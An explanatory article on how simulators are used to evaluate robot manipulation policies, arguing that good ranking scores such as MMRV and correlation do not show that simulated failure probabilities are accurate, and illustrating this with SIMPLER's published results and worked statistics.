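# Ranking robot policies in simulation versus estimating how often they fail

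## Choosing the better policy and knowing how often it fails

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions. In research on manipulation (grasping and moving objects), the policy is now usually a neural network trained on recordings of people steering a robot through the task. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and it outputs movements for the arm and gripper. A generalist policy is a single network that handles many tasks, objects and rooms.

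A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark from the robotics company X Square Robot, describes how a rollout usually goes. A person or a program first arranges the scene. The policy then receives an observation and outputs an action, the robot carries out the action, and the loop repeats until the task succeeds, a failure condition occurs or the time limit passes. The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task, so a policy that gets the cup into the box in 14 out of 20 attempts has a success rate of 70%.

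A failure probability is the chance that a rollout under stated conditions ends in a stated kind of failure, such as a dropped cup. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over a distribution of environments, which is a particular mix of objects, lighting, backgrounds and starting positions. The same policy can therefore have a different failure probability under a different mix. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) reports real-robot tests of a policy named DreamZero under two protocols with different tasks and graders. DreamZero succeeded in 13% of rollouts under one protocol and 32% under the other, so neither figure is its success rate in general.

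### Why real trials are scarce

Rollouts on real robots are slow. With ordinary manual testing, Sandhu and colleagues completed 14.8 rollouts an hour at each robot station, and every 100 rollouts took about four hours of active human work, because someone has to put the objects back in place, watch the arm and grade the outcome. At that pace, 1,000 rollouts take about 68 hours of station time and 40 hours of human work. Automation saves more labour than time. A system that writes its own tasks and grades its own videos cut the human work to five minutes per 100 rollouts, but the robot still completed only 23 an hour.

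This is why most studies, according to Badithela and colleagues, report success rates from about 20 to 40 real trials. Yet the list of things worth testing keeps growing. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) names camera viewpoints, the phrasing of instructions, starting positions and table heights among the factors that vary in ordinary use, and they have far more combinations than any laboratory can test by hand. The same paper warns of bias among human evaluators. A single training run also produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals, and each is a separate policy to test.

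### Running a real-world policy in a simulator

The obvious remedy is to run the rollouts in simulation. Roboticists have long trained policies in simulation and then moved them to real hardware. Simulated evaluation does the reverse, testing a policy trained on real data in a simulator that is unfamiliar to it.

A physics simulator calculates motion and contact from programmed equations and renders images of the scene. The best-known example in this field is SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that Li, Hsu and colleagues built to match two common real robot set-ups (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They collected or made 3D models of the objects and adjusted the simulated arm's settings until it followed recorded commands much as the real arm had. They also placed photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects, because policies can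 react badly to a background that looks computer-made. At each step, the policy receives a rendered image and outputs an action, and the simulator then calculates the new positions of the arm and objects and renders the next image. A programmed rule can use the objects' positions to decide whether the task has succeeded.

Much of this is approximate. Li and colleagues estimated the density of many objects by asking GPT-4 or searching the web for the typical density of the material, and they assigned friction by material too. But on a consumer graphics card, one simulated environment ran about seven times faster than real evaluation, and developers can run many copies at once.

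A video simulator, often called a world model, is a learned model that predicts future camera images from past images and the robot's actions, without using equations of motion. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts each rollout from the first camera images of a real trial. The policy outputs an action, the video model generates the images that should follow, and the policy receives them as its next observation. This loop runs for 30 seconds of generated video. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, then grades the video on a scale from 0 to 5. Nobody has to model the objects or look up their friction, but the video model builds each new image on images it generated earlier, so its mistakes can accumulate. Both the video and the grade also come from a neural network. Testing eight policies over more than 4,000 rollouts took about 100 hours of computing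 on one type of data-centre chip.

### Two uses for the result

Both kinds of simulator produce scores that look just like those from real trials. How they can be used depends on the decision being made.

A developer who has twelve checkpoints from last night's training run and time to try two of them on the robot needs to know how they rank. A simulator that puts the best checkpoints at the top is good enough for this choice, even if all its success rates are twenty points too high. The project page for *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* lists checkpoint selection among SIMPLER's uses. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) makes the same case for a video simulator, which can identify good candidates without real experiments, saving money and shortening each development cycle.

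Someone deciding whether a robot may work near people needs to know its failure probability under stated conditions, which a ranking of the candidates doesn't provide. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a proposal for testing policies before deployment, gives an example of explicit criteria for such a decision. To pass, a policy must succeed in at least 92% of its grasps, have no collisions and drop the object in no more than 3% of rollouts. It must also stay close to a baseline on speed and missed grasps, so the test is partly comparative, but a policy that beats every rival still fails if it drops the object in 5% of rollouts.

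Suppose policies A and B both move glass jars from a conveyor belt to a shelf. In reality, A drops 10% of the jars and B drops 20%. In simulation, A drops 1% and B drops 2%. The simulation ranks the policies correctly and even gets the ratio between their drop rates right, so a developer who uses it to choose A makes the right choice. But a warehouse manager who uses the simulated rate to plan for 5 dropped jars in every 500 will get about 50. If the limit on drops were 3%, both policies would pass in simulation despite exceeding the limit in reality.

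Ranking agreement is the degree to which simulation and reality put policies in the same order. Failure-probability agreement is the degree to which they give the same failure probability for the same policy. Ranking agreement is the weaker property, because exactly correct probabilities would also give the correct order. But approximately correct probabilities can still give the wrong order. Suppose two policies really drop 10% and 11% of the jars, and the simulator gives 11% and 10%. The developer picks the slightly worse policy and loses very little, while the warehouse manager has nearly everything he needs.

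### The case for ranking

The builders of these simulators recognise the difference between the two properties. Li and colleagues want a signal that researchers can consult at any time while improving a policy, and for this they ask that if one policy beats another on the real robot, it should also do so in simulation. They regard any simulator as an imperfect proxy, and say explicitly that they do not aim to replace real trials or reproduce a policy's real behaviour one-to-one. They accordingly judged SIMPLER by a correlation coefficient and by their own score, mean maximum rank violation, which penalises wrong orderings.

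This modest aim is practical. An exact digital copy of a scene requires the centre of mass, inertia and friction of every object, along with realistic materials and light. That is a lot of work even for one kitchen, and infeasible for a thousand. A research group can build a simulator that only has to be realistic enough to preserve comparisons between policies. Such a simulator should be judged against what a developer short of robot time might otherwise use, rather than against a perfect simulator. One alternative is the policy's prediction error on held-out demonstrations, which Li and colleagues found to be a poor guide to which policy does better on the robot.

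*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that a simulator is useful to a developer if it preserves the conclusions that matter, such as which policy performs better and which changes to a scene hurt it most. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a generalist policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs movements.) The paper states that "model selection is fundamentally a relative decision". It argues that, besides ranking policies correctly, a simulator should make them fail under the same kinds of disturbance that make them fail in reality. However, its measure of this rescales each policy's results to show only the relative damage from each disturbance, which removes the absolute success rate.

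Real-world testing has also moved toward ranking policies. *RoboArena* (2025) uses pairwise comparisons of policies by evaluators at different sites, and Sandhu and colleagues likewise turn their real rollouts into a ranking. If tests on physical robots often end in a ranking, it seems odd to criticize a simulator for producing one. A developer's mistakes are also usually minor. When a checkpoint does well in simulation but badly on the robot, the real trial exposes the error and the developer loses an afternoon.

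This is a persuasive case for using simulation during development, but the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that agreement between simulated and real rankings depends on the policies tested. A video simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar states or happens to benefit from a flaw in the generated images. Ranking earlier policies correctly is therefore some evidence that a simulator will rank new ones correctly, but it doesn't guarantee it.

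### Where the case for ranking stops

The argument from relative decisions assumes that one of the candidates will be chosen. That holds for a developer, who has to continue from some checkpoint, and it may also hold in deployment. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) describe choosing which of two policies to deploy as a practical use of simulation, and they say that the simulator must preserve the real ranking for this purpose. They are right if somebody has already decided to deploy one of the two. If deploying neither is an option, the decision also depends on how often the policies fail, and a simulator that reproduces the real ranking perfectly may still not estimate that reliably.

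Nishizawa and colleagues say their benchmark is not meant to show that simulated success rates match real ones. Their simulator usually picked the right policy but missed the real success rates by a wide margin, and they write of the error in the rates and the agreement in ranking that "neither substitutes for the other". Other groups have reached similar positions from different experiments. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) treats comparisons between policies as transferable to the real robot but advises readers to take simulated success rates as an upper bound. Badithela and colleagues accept that simulated and real performance correlate well in aggregate, but hold that simulation alone cannot support rigorous statistical claims about real outcomes. They propose adding a modest number of real trials and using them to correct the simulator.

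None of this contradicts Li and colleagues, who never offered SIMPLER as a way to certify a robot. The problem arises when people call a simulator "validated" because it ranks policies well, then treat its failure rates as validated too.

### Average success, given failures and rare failures

"How often does it fail?" can mean several things, and a simulator may be accurate on one of them and badly wrong on another.

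Average success is the broadest measure. It pools every task and condition in a test and counts only whether the robot finished. Nearly all published comparisons between simulation and reality use this measure or a similar one, such as average progress through the task.

The success rate does not show how often a particular failure occurs, such as dropping a jar, spilling liquid or hitting something with an elbow. A robot may knock over a glass on the way to a plate and still deliver the plate. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated household tasks in which software checks a written safety rule separately from the task itself. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful rollouts broke the rule. Across all rollouts, successful or not, two policies with nearly equal success rates differed by six percentage points in how often they broke it.

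Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in tens or hundreds of rollouts. Suppose an arm strikes a person's hand once in 10,000 attempts. At the 14.8 rollouts an hour that Sandhu and colleagues measured for manual testing, one station would have to run day and night for about four weeks to reach 10,000, and might well record no strike at all. A simulator can run the same number with little effort, so it is most attractive for estimating the probability of rare failures, where real trials are least able to check its results. These estimates also leave the least room for error. A discrepancy of half a percentage point hardly matters to a success rate of 70%, but it is fifty times as large as a probability of one in 10,000.

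## How ranking agreement is calculated and what it ignores

A claim that a simulator agrees with reality is usually based on a short list of success rates. Each policy has one rate from real rollouts and one from simulated rollouts, and a formula reduces the list to a single score. Common formulas respond to different errors, so the same list can score excellently on one and poorly on another.

SIMPLER is a good example to work through because Li and colleagues published every success rate behind their scores. Many later papers report the same ranking score, mean maximum rank violation.

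### The SIMPLER experiment

Li and colleagues ran more than 1,500 paired evaluations on two kinds of robot and eight families of tasks. In addition to using the photographic backgrounds, they projected textures from real images onto the simulated objects and recoloured the arm. They call this combination Visual Matching. They also tried Variant Aggregation, which averages each policy's results over scenes with different rooms, lighting, table textures and clutter instead of matching the real room.

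One task was to pick up an empty Coke can. The real test had 75 trials, with the can in three orientations at 25 positions on the table. In simulation, Li and colleagues repeated the trials with four versions of the arm's colours and averaged the results, because the real arm's appearance changes as it moves. Another task was to open one of three drawers in a cabinet, with 27 real trials. Li and colleagues tested six policies. Three were checkpoints of a policy named RT-1, saved at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end, and the others were three different generalist policies. The table gives their success rates under Visual Matching.

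| Policy | Can, real | Can, simulated | Drawer opening, real | Drawer opening, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (converged) | 85.3% | 85.7% | 81.5% | 60.1% |
| RT-1 (15%) | 92.0% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.3% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | 51.9% | 29.6% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | 33.3% | 15.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | 14.8% | 0.9% |
| RT-1 (start of training) | 13.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

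The real drawer score in the last row rests on only two trials, after which the operators stopped the test.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated success rate, with $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ for the averages over all $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

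A policy adds to the numerator if it is above average in both settings or below average in both. The denominator scales the total to between -1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, but the line can have any upward slope and start at any height, so simulated and real rates don't have to be equal. For the can task, $r$ is 0.976.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. When no two policies tie, a shorter version gives the same answer, where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s real and simulated ranks:

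$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

On the real can task, RT-1 (15%) ranks first, RT-2-X second and RT-1 (converged) third. In simulation, RT-1 (converged) ranks first and RT-1 (15%) third, while the other four policies keep the same ranks. Two policies each differ by two ranks, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho$ is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77.

Both correlations also depend on which results are included. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, includes 16 combinations of training method and task in each correlation. Pooling gives more data points, but some of the agreement may then come from differences between tasks. Suppose two policies succeed on the real robot at rates of 90% and 80% on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator that swaps the two policies' success rates on each task ranks them in the wrong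 order both times, yet the pooled Pearson correlation is 0.96 because both policies still do much better on the easy task in simulation. *H2RBench* adds a ranking score that compares methods within each task to guard against this problem.

### Why Li and colleagues wanted another score

One of the two reasons Li and colleagues give for not relying on Pearson correlation alone is that it is higher when the relationship is closer to a straight line, which a developer choosing between policies doesn't need. If four policies really succeed at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and a simulator gives 0%, 1%, 5% and 80%, the simulator ranks every pair correctly, but $r$ is only 0.81.

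The correlation $r$ is also unstable when the policies have similar success rates. Suppose three policies succeed at 80%, 81% and 82% in reality and at 70%, 71% and 72% in simulation, so that $r$ is 1. If a repeat of the real trials gives 82%, 81% and 80%, $r$ becomes -1. No real success rate changed by more than two percentage points, which is well within the noise of ordinary robot trials.

Spearman correlation can handle the curve but is unreliable when policies are nearly tied. In the same example, it swings from 1 to -1 because it ignores the distances between policies. Swapping two adjacent policies lowers the correlation by the same amount whether they are one point apart or fifty. Li and colleagues therefore wanted a score that weights each mistake by how much it matters on the real robot.

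### Mean maximum rank violation

Their score, MMRV, starts from pairs of policies. A pair that simulation and reality put in the same order has a violation of zero, and a misordered pair has a violation equal to the real gap between the two policies:

$$V(i,j) = |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. MMRV takes each policy's largest violation and averages these over the policies:

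$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} V(i,j)$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the example of the three similar policies, the repeat trials would raise it only from 0 to about 0.017.

On the can task, the simulator misorders three pairs:

- RT-1 (15%) and RT-1 (converged), with a real gap of 0.067
- RT-2-X and RT-1 (converged), with a real gap of 0.054
- RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X, with a real gap of 0.013

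The largest violation is 0.067 for each of the two RT-1 checkpoints and 0.054 for RT-2-X. The other three policies have none. The total is 0.188, so the average over the six policies is 0.031.

That is a good score, and rightly so if the goal is to choose a policy. A developer who picked RT-1 (converged), which does best in simulation, would get a real success rate less than seven percentage points below that of the best policy. But simulated failure rates can be far from the real ones. RT-1 (15%) fails in 8% of real trials and 29% of simulated ones. That is about half as often as RT-1 (converged) in real trials, but twice as often in simulation.

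SIMPLER with Visual Matching has an average MMRV of 0.056 and an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 across the can-picking, drawer and Move Near tasks. Variant Aggregation does less well, at 0.143 and 0.778. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on recorded demonstrations gives 0.375 and 0.308. These results are strong evidence in SIMPLER's favour for a developer with limited robot time.

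One set of results can score better than another on MMRV but worse on Spearman correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested five newer policies in SIMPLER. When the scene's visual appearance changed, the Spearman correlation was 0.7 and MMRV was 0.102. When the object layout changed, Spearman fell to 0.3, but MMRV improved to 0.056. The layout test misordered more pairs, but the policies in those pairs were closer in real-world performance.

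MMRV weights each ranking mistake only by the gap between the two policies' real success rates. In Move Near, where the robot has to place one named object next to another, Octo-Base succeeded in 35.0% of real trials and 4.2% of simulated ones. The start-of-training checkpoint succeeded in 1.7% of real trials and 5.0% of simulated ones. The simulator misordered only this pair, which accounts for the task's entire MMRV of 0.111. If Octo-Base had scored 5.1% in simulation, MMRV would have been zero, even though its simulated success rate would still have been about 30 points too low.

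Any score based on gaps in real-world performance between policies needs real trials that can establish which policy is better. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) does not report MMRV because its trials established the order of two policies with confidence on only two of five tasks.

### Measuring the error in the rates

Two simpler formulas compare each simulated rate directly with its real counterpart. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference, and the mean bias error (MBE) keeps the sign:

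$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |S_i-R_i| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MBE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i-R_i)$$

A positive MBE means that the simulator overestimates success rates on average. If failure means not completing the task, failure rates have the same MAE as success rates, and their MBE has the opposite sign. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the MBE but not in the MAE, so the MBE can be zero even when every simulated rate is wrong, but the MAE is zero only when they are all right.

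On the drawer-opening task, the simulated order matches the real order exactly (MMRV 0.000, Spearman 1), and Pearson is 0.983. But the MAE is about 17 percentage points, or 20 without the checkpoint that had only two real trials. The best policy fails in 39.9% of simulated trials, more than twice its 18.5% failure rate in real ones.

SIMPLER underestimates success rates for drawers but overestimates them elsewhere. When a second type of robot put an eggplant in a basket, Octo-Base succeeded in 23.3% of real trials and 43.1% of simulated ones, and a related policy, Octo-Small, succeeded in 43.3% and 56.9%. MMRV is 0.000 for this task too. A user who added 20 points to every simulated success rate, based on the drawer results, would make the eggplant estimates less accurate.

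Li and colleagues acknowledge that MMRV covers only relative performance. In an appendix, they pair it with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether a policy's real and simulated outcomes differ by more than chance would explain. The difference was significant for three of the six policies on the can task but only one on drawer opening, where the average error was larger. However, drawer opening had only 27 real trials, compared with 75 for the can task, and the test can easily miss a large difference when there is little data.

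Some later papers report bias alongside ranking scores. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, built a video simulator for a surgical robot and compared it with the real machine on four suturing tasks, using three policies at two stages of training each. Human raters judged the generated videos. The MBE was 0.140, so simulated success rates were on average 14 percentage points too high. A version of the simulator trained without examples of failure had an MBE of 0.325, but its MMRV was only slightly higher, at 0.146 compared with 0.129, and Pearson correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Someone who saw only the ranking scores would have thought the two versions were similar in quality.

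The direction of the bias also varies between video simulators. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports accurate rankings and a strong linear correlation for eight versions of a policy, but the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

### Changes that leave the ranking scores the same

Suppose every simulated success rate $S_i$ is replaced with $g(S_i)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then $g(S_i)<g(S_j)$ exactly when $S_i<S_j$, so every policy keeps its rank and Spearman correlation stays the same. MMRV also stays the same, because it uses the simulated rates only to determine whether $S_i<S_j$. For example, halving or squaring every simulated success rate would change neither score.

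Squaring generally changes the Pearson correlation, but a linear change with a positive slope does not. If $S_i$ becomes $a+bS_i$ with $b>0$, the average becomes $a+b\bar S$, so each policy's distance from the average becomes $b(S_i-\bar S)$, which doesn't depend on $a$. The factor $b$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the correlation, so it cancels.

For example, suppose each simulated success rate in SIMPLER's drawer-opening results were replaced with 90% plus a tenth of its original value. All six policies would then succeed between 90% and 96% of the time in simulation, including the checkpoint that never opened a drawer on the real robot.

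| Score | Can, SIMPLER | Drawer opening, SIMPLER | Drawer opening, altered rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.976 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Spearman | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMRV | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MAE | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| MBE | -0.12 | -0.17 | +0.51 |

The altered simulator is off by 51 points on average and still has the same three agreement scores as the original.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* describes Pearson correlation as capturing "score-level calibration" because it responds to the size of the scores. Pearson correlation does respond to the relative spacing of scores, but for the reason given above, it does not measure calibration in the sense that a simulated success rate of 90% corresponds to a real rate of about 90%. The paper's mean absolute error is calculated on its rescaled measure of disturbances, not on success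 rates.

A simulator can score perfectly on both Pearson correlation and MMRV and still give success rates that are far off. In SIMPLER's block-stacking task, two of the three policies failed every trial, both real and simulated. The third, Octo-Small, succeeded in 12.5% of real trials and 4.2% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is 1.000 and the MMRV is 0.000, even though the simulation underestimates Octo-Small's success rate by about a factor of three.

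Accurate simulated rates do guarantee a low MMRV. Suppose every simulated rate is within $e$ of the real rate. The simulator can reverse the order of two policies only if their combined errors are at least as large as the real gap between them, so that gap can't exceed $2e$. Every violation is therefore at most $2e$, and so is MMRV. For example, if all the simulated rates are within one percentage point of the real ones, MMRV is at most 0.02. The altered drawer results show that MMRV can also be low when the rates are inaccurate.

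Li and colleagues also varied the simulated physics, testing 16 combinations of can mass (10 to 80 grams) and gripper friction (0.25 to 2.0). MMRV was 0.031 in every combination, and Pearson correlation stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. Success rates moved by up to 15% in this test and a similar one on the drawers. Li and colleagues conclude that SIMPLER works without precise measurements of mass and friction. That is a fair conclusion for ranking these six policies, but a shift of up to 15% from a guessed parameter is hard to dismiss when estimating how often one of them drops the can.

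### Why highly reliable policies get a good MMRV

Every violation is either zero or the real gap between two policies. No gap can be larger than the distance between the best and worst real success rates, and an average of violations can't exceed the largest of them. Therefore

$$\mathrm{MMRV} \le R_{\max}-R_{\min}$$

Suppose every policy under test fails less than once in 1,000 real trials. Their true success rates all lie above 0.999, so they differ by less than 0.001, and an MMRV calculated from those rates is also below 0.001, whatever the simulator produces. The simulator could reverse the whole ranking, or give every policy a failure rate of 40%, and the MMRV would still look far better than SIMPLER's 0.031 on the can task. MMRV weights each ranking error by the gap in real success rates, which makes it tolerant of noise among similar policies but nearly useless for policies that seldom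 fail.

In the block-stacking task, real success rates run from 0 to 0.125, so MMRV can't exceed 0.125. Ranking the policies by their prediction error on demonstrations gives 0.125, the worst possible score. Yet this looks better than the 0.412 the same method gets on the can task. MMRV values from different tasks are therefore hard to compare without knowing each task's range of real success rates.

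Pearson and Spearman correlation have no such ceiling, and a reversed ranking gives a strongly negative value no matter how close together the policies are. But neither shows whether the simulated rates are too high or too low overall, and small fluctuations affect them more than they affect the other scores.

### Ties

MMRV also treats ties in an odd way, because its formula uses a strict inequality. Imagine a broken simulator in which every policy always fails to open the drawer. All the simulated success rates are zero, so $S_i<S_j$ is false for every pair. In reality $R_i<R_j$ is true whenever policy $j$ is better than policy $i$. The formula therefore assigns a violation to the worse policy in each pair and none to the better one. Each policy's largest violation is its distance from the best policy, and the average of these distances is

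$$R_{\max}-\bar R = 0.815-0.420 = 0.395$$

The broken simulator's score is bad, but well below the 0.667 that a completely reversed ranking of the same six policies would get. If we calculate MMRV from failure rates instead of success rates, the violation is assigned to the better policy in each tied pair, and the score becomes 0.420 for the same simulator. Pearson and Spearman correlation are undefined in this case because the formula divides zero by zero.

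If the six policies instead had simulated success rates of 0.05%, 0.04%, 0.03%, 0.02%, 0.01% and 0%, in the correct order, MMRV would fall from 0.395 to zero. The simulator would still be practically as bad as before at estimating how often the robot fails to open a drawer.

The tie penalty also offers little protection when policies are reliable. Suppose a simulator never shows a failure, and every policy fails less than once in 1,000 real trials. The simulated success rates are all tied at 100%, but the penalty is still below 0.001.

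Nishizawa and colleagues handle ties differently. They calculate the share of two-policy comparisons in which simulation picks the same winner as the real trials, excluding real ties and counting a tie in simulation as a disagreement. Their score ignores the size of the real gap. If both policies do worse after a change to the simulated scene but keep their order, Nishizawa and colleagues call this a change in rates rather than a ranking failure. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates simulated scenes, keeps MMRV but sometimes applies it to a normalised reward instead of the success rate. In that case, even the real gaps don't measure differences in how often the robot succeeds.

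### The same MMRV with different errors

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of Visual Matching mattered. Three policies, RT-1 (converged), RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X, opened and closed drawers in seven versions of the simulated scene, which differed in the background, the drawer's texture and the arm's colours. For each version, they report MMRV and a "success gap", which the printed rates show is the mean absolute error over the three policies and two tasks.

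| Background | Drawer | Arm | MMRV | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-made | Original | Original | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| Computer-made | Matched | Original | 0.087 | 0.266 |
| Computer-made | Original | Matched | 0.087 | 0.272 |
| Computer-made | Matched | Matched | 0.087 | 0.328 |
| Photograph | Original | Original | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| Photograph | Matched | Original | 0.142 | 0.253 |
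| Photograph | Matched | Matched | 0.050 | 0.136 |

The complete treatment in the last row is best on both measures, which supports Li and colleagues' advice to use it. Five other versions share an MMRV of 0.087, which is the average of their scores on two tasks. In all five, the simulator orders the policies correctly for opening drawers, which gives a score of zero. For closing drawers, it ranks RT-1-X first, although RT-1-X is last in reality, which gives a score of 0.173.

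One of the five uses a computer-made background, the original drawer and a matched arm. There, the simulator also swaps the two RT-1 checkpoints, which completely reverses the order for closing drawers. The score doesn't change because MMRV uses only each policy's largest violation, and this extra mistake involves a smaller gap.

The average error in the success rate ranges from 19.8 to 32.8 percentage points across those five versions. The version with the worst MMRV, 0.142, has a smaller average error than four of them.

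## How few policies and few real trials affect the score

Li and colleagues compared those seven drawer scenes using three policies, each with 27 real trials for opening drawers and 27 for closing them. The scores would have been different with other policies or with a repeat of the same trials. These are separate sources of error, since a study can have thousands of rollouts but only a few policies, or many policies but too few trials of each to know its success rate.

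### Correlations from a handful of policies

The usual way to put an interval around a Pearson correlation is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near -1 and 1 so that the error becomes roughly normal:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$, where $N$ is the number of policies. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $z$, and converting its two ends back to correlations gives the interval for the correlation.

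For SIMPLER's can task, $r$ is 0.976 with six policies. This gives a $z$ of 2.21 with a standard error of 0.58, so the interval for $z$ runs from 1.07 to 3.34. Converting back to a correlation gives an interval of about 0.79 to 1.00. *SimGym* (2026), a framework that simulates online shoppers, uses the same formula with 50 shops. With 50 policies, a correlation of 0.976 would have an interval of 0.96 to 0.99.

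With three policies, $N-3$ is zero and the formula gives no interval. Three policies can come in six possible orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the right order one time in six. If simulated and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed, their Pearson correlation across three policies would still exceed 0.9 about one time in seven.

Small sets like this are common. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) built a simulated copy of a workspace from a short video and compared three types of policy on two tasks, with 15 trials per policy and task. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, and MMRV was zero on both tasks. Random orders, drawn separately for each task, would both be right one time in 36, so this is some evidence of ranking agreement. The evidence is weaker if the same type of policy tends to be best at everything, because the second task then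 adds little. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared three policies on a single task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and on the real robot. Choosing the failing policy at random would match that result one time in three.

Fisher's interval also assumes that the policies are independent random draws from a larger population in which simulated and real success rates follow a joint normal distribution. Robot studies rarely meet these assumptions. Three of SIMPLER's six policies are checkpoints of one network, researchers choose policies by hand, and success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. The interval of 0.79 to 1.00 is therefore only a rough guide to the uncertainty from having just six policies.

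Bootstrapping, or resampling, avoids the assumption of normality. Thousands of times, a new set of policies is drawn from the original ones, allowing repeats, and the correlation is recalculated. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. However, bootstrapping can't make up for having too few policies. With three policies, two-thirds of the draws contain exactly two different ones. A straight line passes through any two points, so the correlation in those draws is 1 or -1, or undefined if the two policies tie in simulation or in real trials.

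*Critical Interval MSE* (2026) resamples the rollouts instead, to measure how much a limited number of them affects a correlation. The paper tests whether a policy's prediction errors on recorded demonstrations reveal how well it does on the robot. Its preferred error score has a correlation of -0.74 with real performance, with an interval of -0.78 to -0.68. The correlation is negative because larger errors should go with worse performance. The interval is narrow, but it covers only noise in the rollouts, not how much the correlation might change with other policies.

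### How the choice of policies raises the score

Pearson correlation is unstable when policies have similar success rates, and a simulator can get a high correlation largely because the policies' success rates are very different.

Suppose each simulated rate equals the real rate plus a random error. If the real rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and the errors a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is about

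$$r \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With simulator errors of 10 percentage points, the correlation is about 0.45 when the policies' real rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. It rises to about 0.95 when the standard deviation is 30 points, even though the simulator is equally inaccurate in both cases.

SIMPLER's can task has this wide range because the start-of-training checkpoint and Octo-Base did far worse on the real robot than the other four policies. The scores change a lot when recalculated without those two weak policies.

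| Score on the can task | All six policies | Four best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.976 | 0.62 |
| Spearman | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| MMRV | 0.031 | 0.047 |

Eight of the 15 pairs contain one strong and one weak policy, and the simulator ranks all eight correctly. Among the four best policies, it ranks three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. MMRV is also higher for these four alone, because the weak policies had no violations and lowered the average.

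Including weak policies is reasonable, because a developer needs a simulator that can reveal a bad checkpoint, and a wide range of policies tests this. Sato and colleagues say they trained an additional type of policy to cover "a wider range of performance". But a correlation obtained this way is poor evidence that the simulator can show which of two good policies is better. Choosing between good policies is harder, and developers usually have to do it just before deployment.

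### Pooling several tasks

Another way to get more points is to combine tasks. *H2RBench* sensibly pools its four training methods across four tasks because rank statistics from only four methods are unstable. When the methods learned from both robot and human demonstrations, the pooled Pearson correlation was 0.894 and the Spearman correlation was 0.851. By Fisher's formula, a correlation of 0.894 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.96 with 16 points and -0.48 to 1.00 with four.

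However, the narrower interval assumes 16 independent points, but they come from only four methods and four tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks can also hide a wrong ranking of the methods within each task.

The invented results below have the same layout, with four methods and four tasks. Each cell gives the real success rate followed by the simulated one, in percent.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
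|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 / 74 | 66 / 54 | 46 / 34 | 26 / 14 |
| B | 82 / 78 | 62 / 58 | 42 / 38 | 22 / 18 |
| C | 78 / 82 | 58 / 62 | 38 / 42 | 18 / 22 |
| D | 74 / 86 | 54 / 66 | 34 / 46 | 14 / 26 |

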